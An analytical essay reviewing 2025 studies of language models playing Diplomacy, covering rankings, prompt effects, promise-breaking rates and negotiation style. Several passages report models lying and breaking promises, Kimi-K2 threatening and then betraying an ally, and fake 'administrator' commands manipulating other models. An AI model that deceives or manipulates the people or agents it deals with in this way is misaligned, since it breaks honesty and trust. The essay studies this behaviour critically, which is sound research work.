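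| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The ± figures appear to be 95% confidence intervals, since this fits the significance test for o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, the top six models are too close to rank, but their lead over the bottom five is statistically significant.

Models with greater general ability tended to score higher. Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the Diplomacy scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Differences in the ratings would account for about 42% of the differences in Diplomacy scores. Duffy and colleagues also conclude that larger models do better, which is broadly true, although Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, finished ahead of a Qwen model with 235 billion.

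These scores can't be converted into a share of the points. Surviving is worth 25 by itself, so a player would score 31.1, as Mistral Small did, by surviving every game with about six centers. o3's 41.2 could come from surviving every game with 16 centers, or from a mix of quick wins and poor results. Those two records would earn different scores under the system used in Cicero's league, so o3's average can't be soundly compared with Cicero's 25.8%.

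Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the software had given them a list of legal ones. At that rate, a player with ten units would waste about one order per turn. Most models made more errors as they gained units, which is when a player is trying to finish the game, but o3's errors barely increased. Cicero's planner avoided this problem, and an experienced person would seldom make so many mistakes.

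### o3 and Kimi-K2, with and without talk

A player's relations with the other powers usually worsen as it grows. Of the two leaders, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even with a large army, but Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations were holding it back, because it tended not to take territory from its allies. To test this, they ran the same games without any messages.

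o3 beat Kimi-K2 by an average of 0.65 points when the models could talk (p = 0.79) and 3.1 points when they couldn't (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. So o3 was probably the stronger player when they couldn't talk, but there was no clear difference when they could.

The experiment doesn't establish that talk changed the result. The gap between the models changed by about 2.5 points, but the standard error of that change, estimated from the p-values, is nearly 3 points, so a change of this size would be quite common by chance. Finding out whether o3 loses some of its advantage when it can talk would take several times as many games.

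Even if the effect is real, it may have more to do with Kimi-K2's threats than with o3's loyalty. Talking helps a player a lot when an opponent gives in easily, as Devstral Small did in one game. Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Devstral Small's Italy pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice or face "war with a French boot on your throat". In return, France would move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany, deep in Italian territory. Italy did everything it was told, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908, and Kimi-K2 noted in its diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome.

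Kimi-K2 gave in just as easily in another game, where it played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In the fall of 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although Turkey could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople and then moved against Ankara. By the fall of 1905, Turkey was down to its last unit, and o3 asked it to disband, promising an honorable exit and no trouble "in any future games". Kimi-K2 agreed and gave o3 some information about Italy's plans.

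Duffy and colleagues take the two games as a sign that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents, bullying weak ones and giving in to strong ones. That's possible, but Kimi-K2 also had a dominant France in the first game and a threatened Turkey in the second, and many players are bolder when they are winning. Separating the two explanations would require giving Kimi-K2 the same position against each opponent.

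The more basic problem is that neither victim could recognize a bad deal. Each immediately gave up something valuable in return for a promise that the other side had no reason to keep. The programs in the 2018 negotiation competition had the same weakness. General-purpose models can now largely discuss a deal in ordinary English, but these games suggest that, in 2025, some good ones were still poor at deciding whether to accept it.

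### Nine wins instead of three

Many of the models were also far too passive. With the basic instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. A hold can be sensible in defense, but a player who mostly stands still can't conquer anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times:

- The first version told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second. Holds fell to 45.8%.
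- The second added that nearly every hold is a wasted turn and that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend. Holds fell to 40.8%.
- The third was much blunter. It made the model name the centers it would capture, and told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24.1%.

Playing France, Devstral Small won three of ten games with the basic instructions. With the third version, it won nine of ten and captured nearly twice as many centers. If the instructions made no difference, a gap in wins that large would occur about 2% of the time, even with only ten games each.

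Nobody had retrained the model, so it must already have been able to make the better moves. Much of its weakness came from not knowing what kind of play works in Diplomacy. A single sentence of advice can fix that for a new human player too, but an experienced player wouldn't need it.

Some of the other improvements had nothing to do with strategy. Duffy and colleagues tested them by replaying a single turn between 30 and 120 times with different instructions, which took about one-eightieth of the text processing that full games would have. Devstral Small made more successful orders when the software repeated the legal moves in a short list at the end of the prompt. It also did better when it was given a dozen examples, and when the software left out the orders from earlier turns, which tended to influence it. Adding an explanation of how support works to those examples improved its ordinary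 moves but barely improved its supports.

The prompt can also change which model looks best. In August 2025, Every reported that replacing the basic prompt with an aggressive one turned OpenAI's GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model with the basic prompt, and o3 led overall.

Even the basic prompt, which Duffy and colleagues kept simple to measure how models play "out-of-the-box", told models to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. Devstral Small was also an ideal opponent to attack. An overextended France may get away with leaving its home centers open against six timid neighbors, but good human players would notice and agree to attack it together. The prompt that won nine out of ten games here could easily do worse than the basic one against stronger players.

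### Broken promises and easy targets

Every's stories about lying came without counts. Duffy and colleagues later counted broken promises for four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the promises in the messages, and another judged from the next orders whether France had kept them. These are the shares of promises that the models broke:

| Model | Peace or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
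|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The overall average ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues think the models have some grasp of strategy, since they keep promises that require little of them and break those that would limit their freedom.

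Incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and models like Mistral Small did nothing most of the time. To keep a promise of support, it has to write an order that the software does not list and that is of a type small models often got wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. Such mistakes hurt the ally as much as deliberate betrayals do, but they are not evidence that the models are dishonest.

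The promises of peace are more informative, because keeping them doesn't require difficult orders. Kimi-K2 broke about half of these promises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer than one in five. The difference between the models is probably real, although eight games each is a small sample.

The judging was only moderately reliable. Three judges agreed on 84% of 50 messages, but all three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could easily make the same mistakes. The rates of broken commitments also can't be compared with Cicero's, because the Cicero study measured them as a share of all messages and this one as a share of promises. The four models did not include o3 or any Claude model, so the counts can't confirm the contrast Every drew between them.

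In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion using a position from 1920 in which the other six powers, all played by Mistral Small, regarded one player as an enemy. They told that player to win the others over by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologizing or lying. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Messages posing as commands from an administrator worked 31% of the time and shifted the other powers' ratings of the player by more than twice as much.

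A success meant only that another power stopped rating the player as an enemy, not that it helped the player or called off an attack. The fake commands also show that a model can beat other models in ways that have nothing to do with Diplomacy and that probably wouldn't work on a person.

### Messages compared with people's

To play with people, a general-purpose model would also have to write messages that they wanted to answer. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly. They took 1,000 negotiation periods from human games on webDiplomacy and had three models reply to the last message in each. Another model then checked every reply for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring.

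All three models differed clearly from people. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, was the closest. A version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1 was the furthest, which suggests that training on mathematics and code does not make a model write more like a human negotiator. All three had trouble with personal opinions and reassurance, which matter to a nervous ally.

Li and colleagues further trained the models on 18,420 turns of dialogue from periods in which the human player gained supply centers. The models then built rapport, paid compliments and apologized more like people do, but the gaps in personal opinions and reassurance mostly remained. This was a return to specialized training like Cicero's.

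It is unclear how much any of this matters for winning. In the human games, players who discussed moves more tended to gain more centers that year (a correlation of 0.24), as did players who showed more rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, accounting for about 6% and 4% of the variance in gains. Causation could also run the other way, since a player who is doing well has more to discuss and more people who want to talk. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games. Cicero outplayed people despite being less persuasive, so a model may not need to negotiate as people do in order to beat them.

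The models in this study were also small, and two had only 8 billion parameters. A much larger model might write more like a person without extra training.

### Later models

In June 2026, the *Diplomacy Arena* page on CodeSOTA, a website that ranks tests for AI, listed 15 models, including some newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% each, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 57% each. GPT-5, apparently on a setting with minimal reasoning, scored 54%. AFM-4.5B, a very small model, scored lowest with 31%.

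The 15 scores average 49.5%, about what one would expect if each were the proportion of opponents that a model finished ahead of. They can't be shares of the points in ordinary seven-player games, which would average about 14.3% among players who meet each other. CodeSOTA does not explain the measure or name the opponents, so a score of 60% might mean that Gemini 3 Pro is only slightly better than a typical model on the list.

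If the scores are at all comparable, progress at the top was slow. o3, released in April 2025, scored within two points of the leader and ahead of several models released months later. The table includes no models from 2026, so it can't show whether the strongest current ones would score well above these.

More recent evidence comes from the party game Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill off the good players. Patel described many matches between AI models in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026). Patel found that models could now scheme together in secret, with a lot of improvised bluffing, and that other models could reason together to expose them. The models were still limited in planning over a long game.

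This makes it plausible that newer models would be better at deception in Diplomacy than those of 2025. But members of the evil team know who their partners are, and the rules give them all the same goal. Allies in Diplomacy may want different results, so a player has to decide each year whether an ally is still worth trusting, and a weakness in long-term planning would hurt there. The players in Patel's matches were also all AI models.

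### What a win over other models leaves open

The 2025 tests show that general-purpose models can play a complete game of full press, bargain in fluent English and sometimes carry out a long deception. They don't establish human-level play, because the scores depend so much on the test conditions.

The opponents matter most in interpreting o3's score. Devstral Small is much better than the random players that DipNet swept, but it gave in to threats and needed firm instructions to play actively. The score is good evidence that o3 was better than Devstral Small, but it would take a different experiment to show that o3 was better than an ordinary member of webDiplomacy.

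All the models played France, so the assigned power is less of a problem for comparing them. It does affect claims about how good a model is in absolute terms, because a model that can play France might do very badly as Austria, which has to find allies quickly or be eliminated.

The list of legal moves is the least unfair advantage, because a website can give people much the same help with a menu of possible orders. The routes and nearby threats help more, but a person can see these on the map. Cicero also had plenty of built-in assistance, and its league score still fairly measured how the whole system performed. A good result with a general-purpose model would likewise be due to the model, the instructions and the software together.

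Some of the conditions may also have made the models look worse than they were. The models had little time to think, only a few lines of advice in the basic version, and partners too weak to plan a good joint attack. Human players might be better allies, and a fluent language model should be good at adopting their ideas.

Duffy and colleagues suggested human opponents as a next step. The computing for such a test would be fairly cheap. The 20 games with o3 cost about $250 at 2025 prices, or $12.50 each, so a series as long as Cicero's would cost around $500. Finding enough willing players and deciding whether to tell them they were playing against a language model would be harder.

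Users of the forecasting site Manifold have bet play money on almost exactly this experiment. The question *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players* is about whether a model not specifically trained on Diplomacy will score above the human average in a series of 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. In December 2025, users put the chance at 58%. The length of the series comes from Cicero's games, but the model doesn't have to double its opponents' average, as Cicero did. The terms also don't specify full press, or whether the opponents must know they are playing an AI.

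A forecast of 58% reflects doubts about both the models' skill and whether anyone will run the games, so it isn't an estimate of how well the models play. Luck could also decide the outcome, since a model exactly as good as its human opponents would pass about half the time. If three teams each tried with such a model, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 90%.
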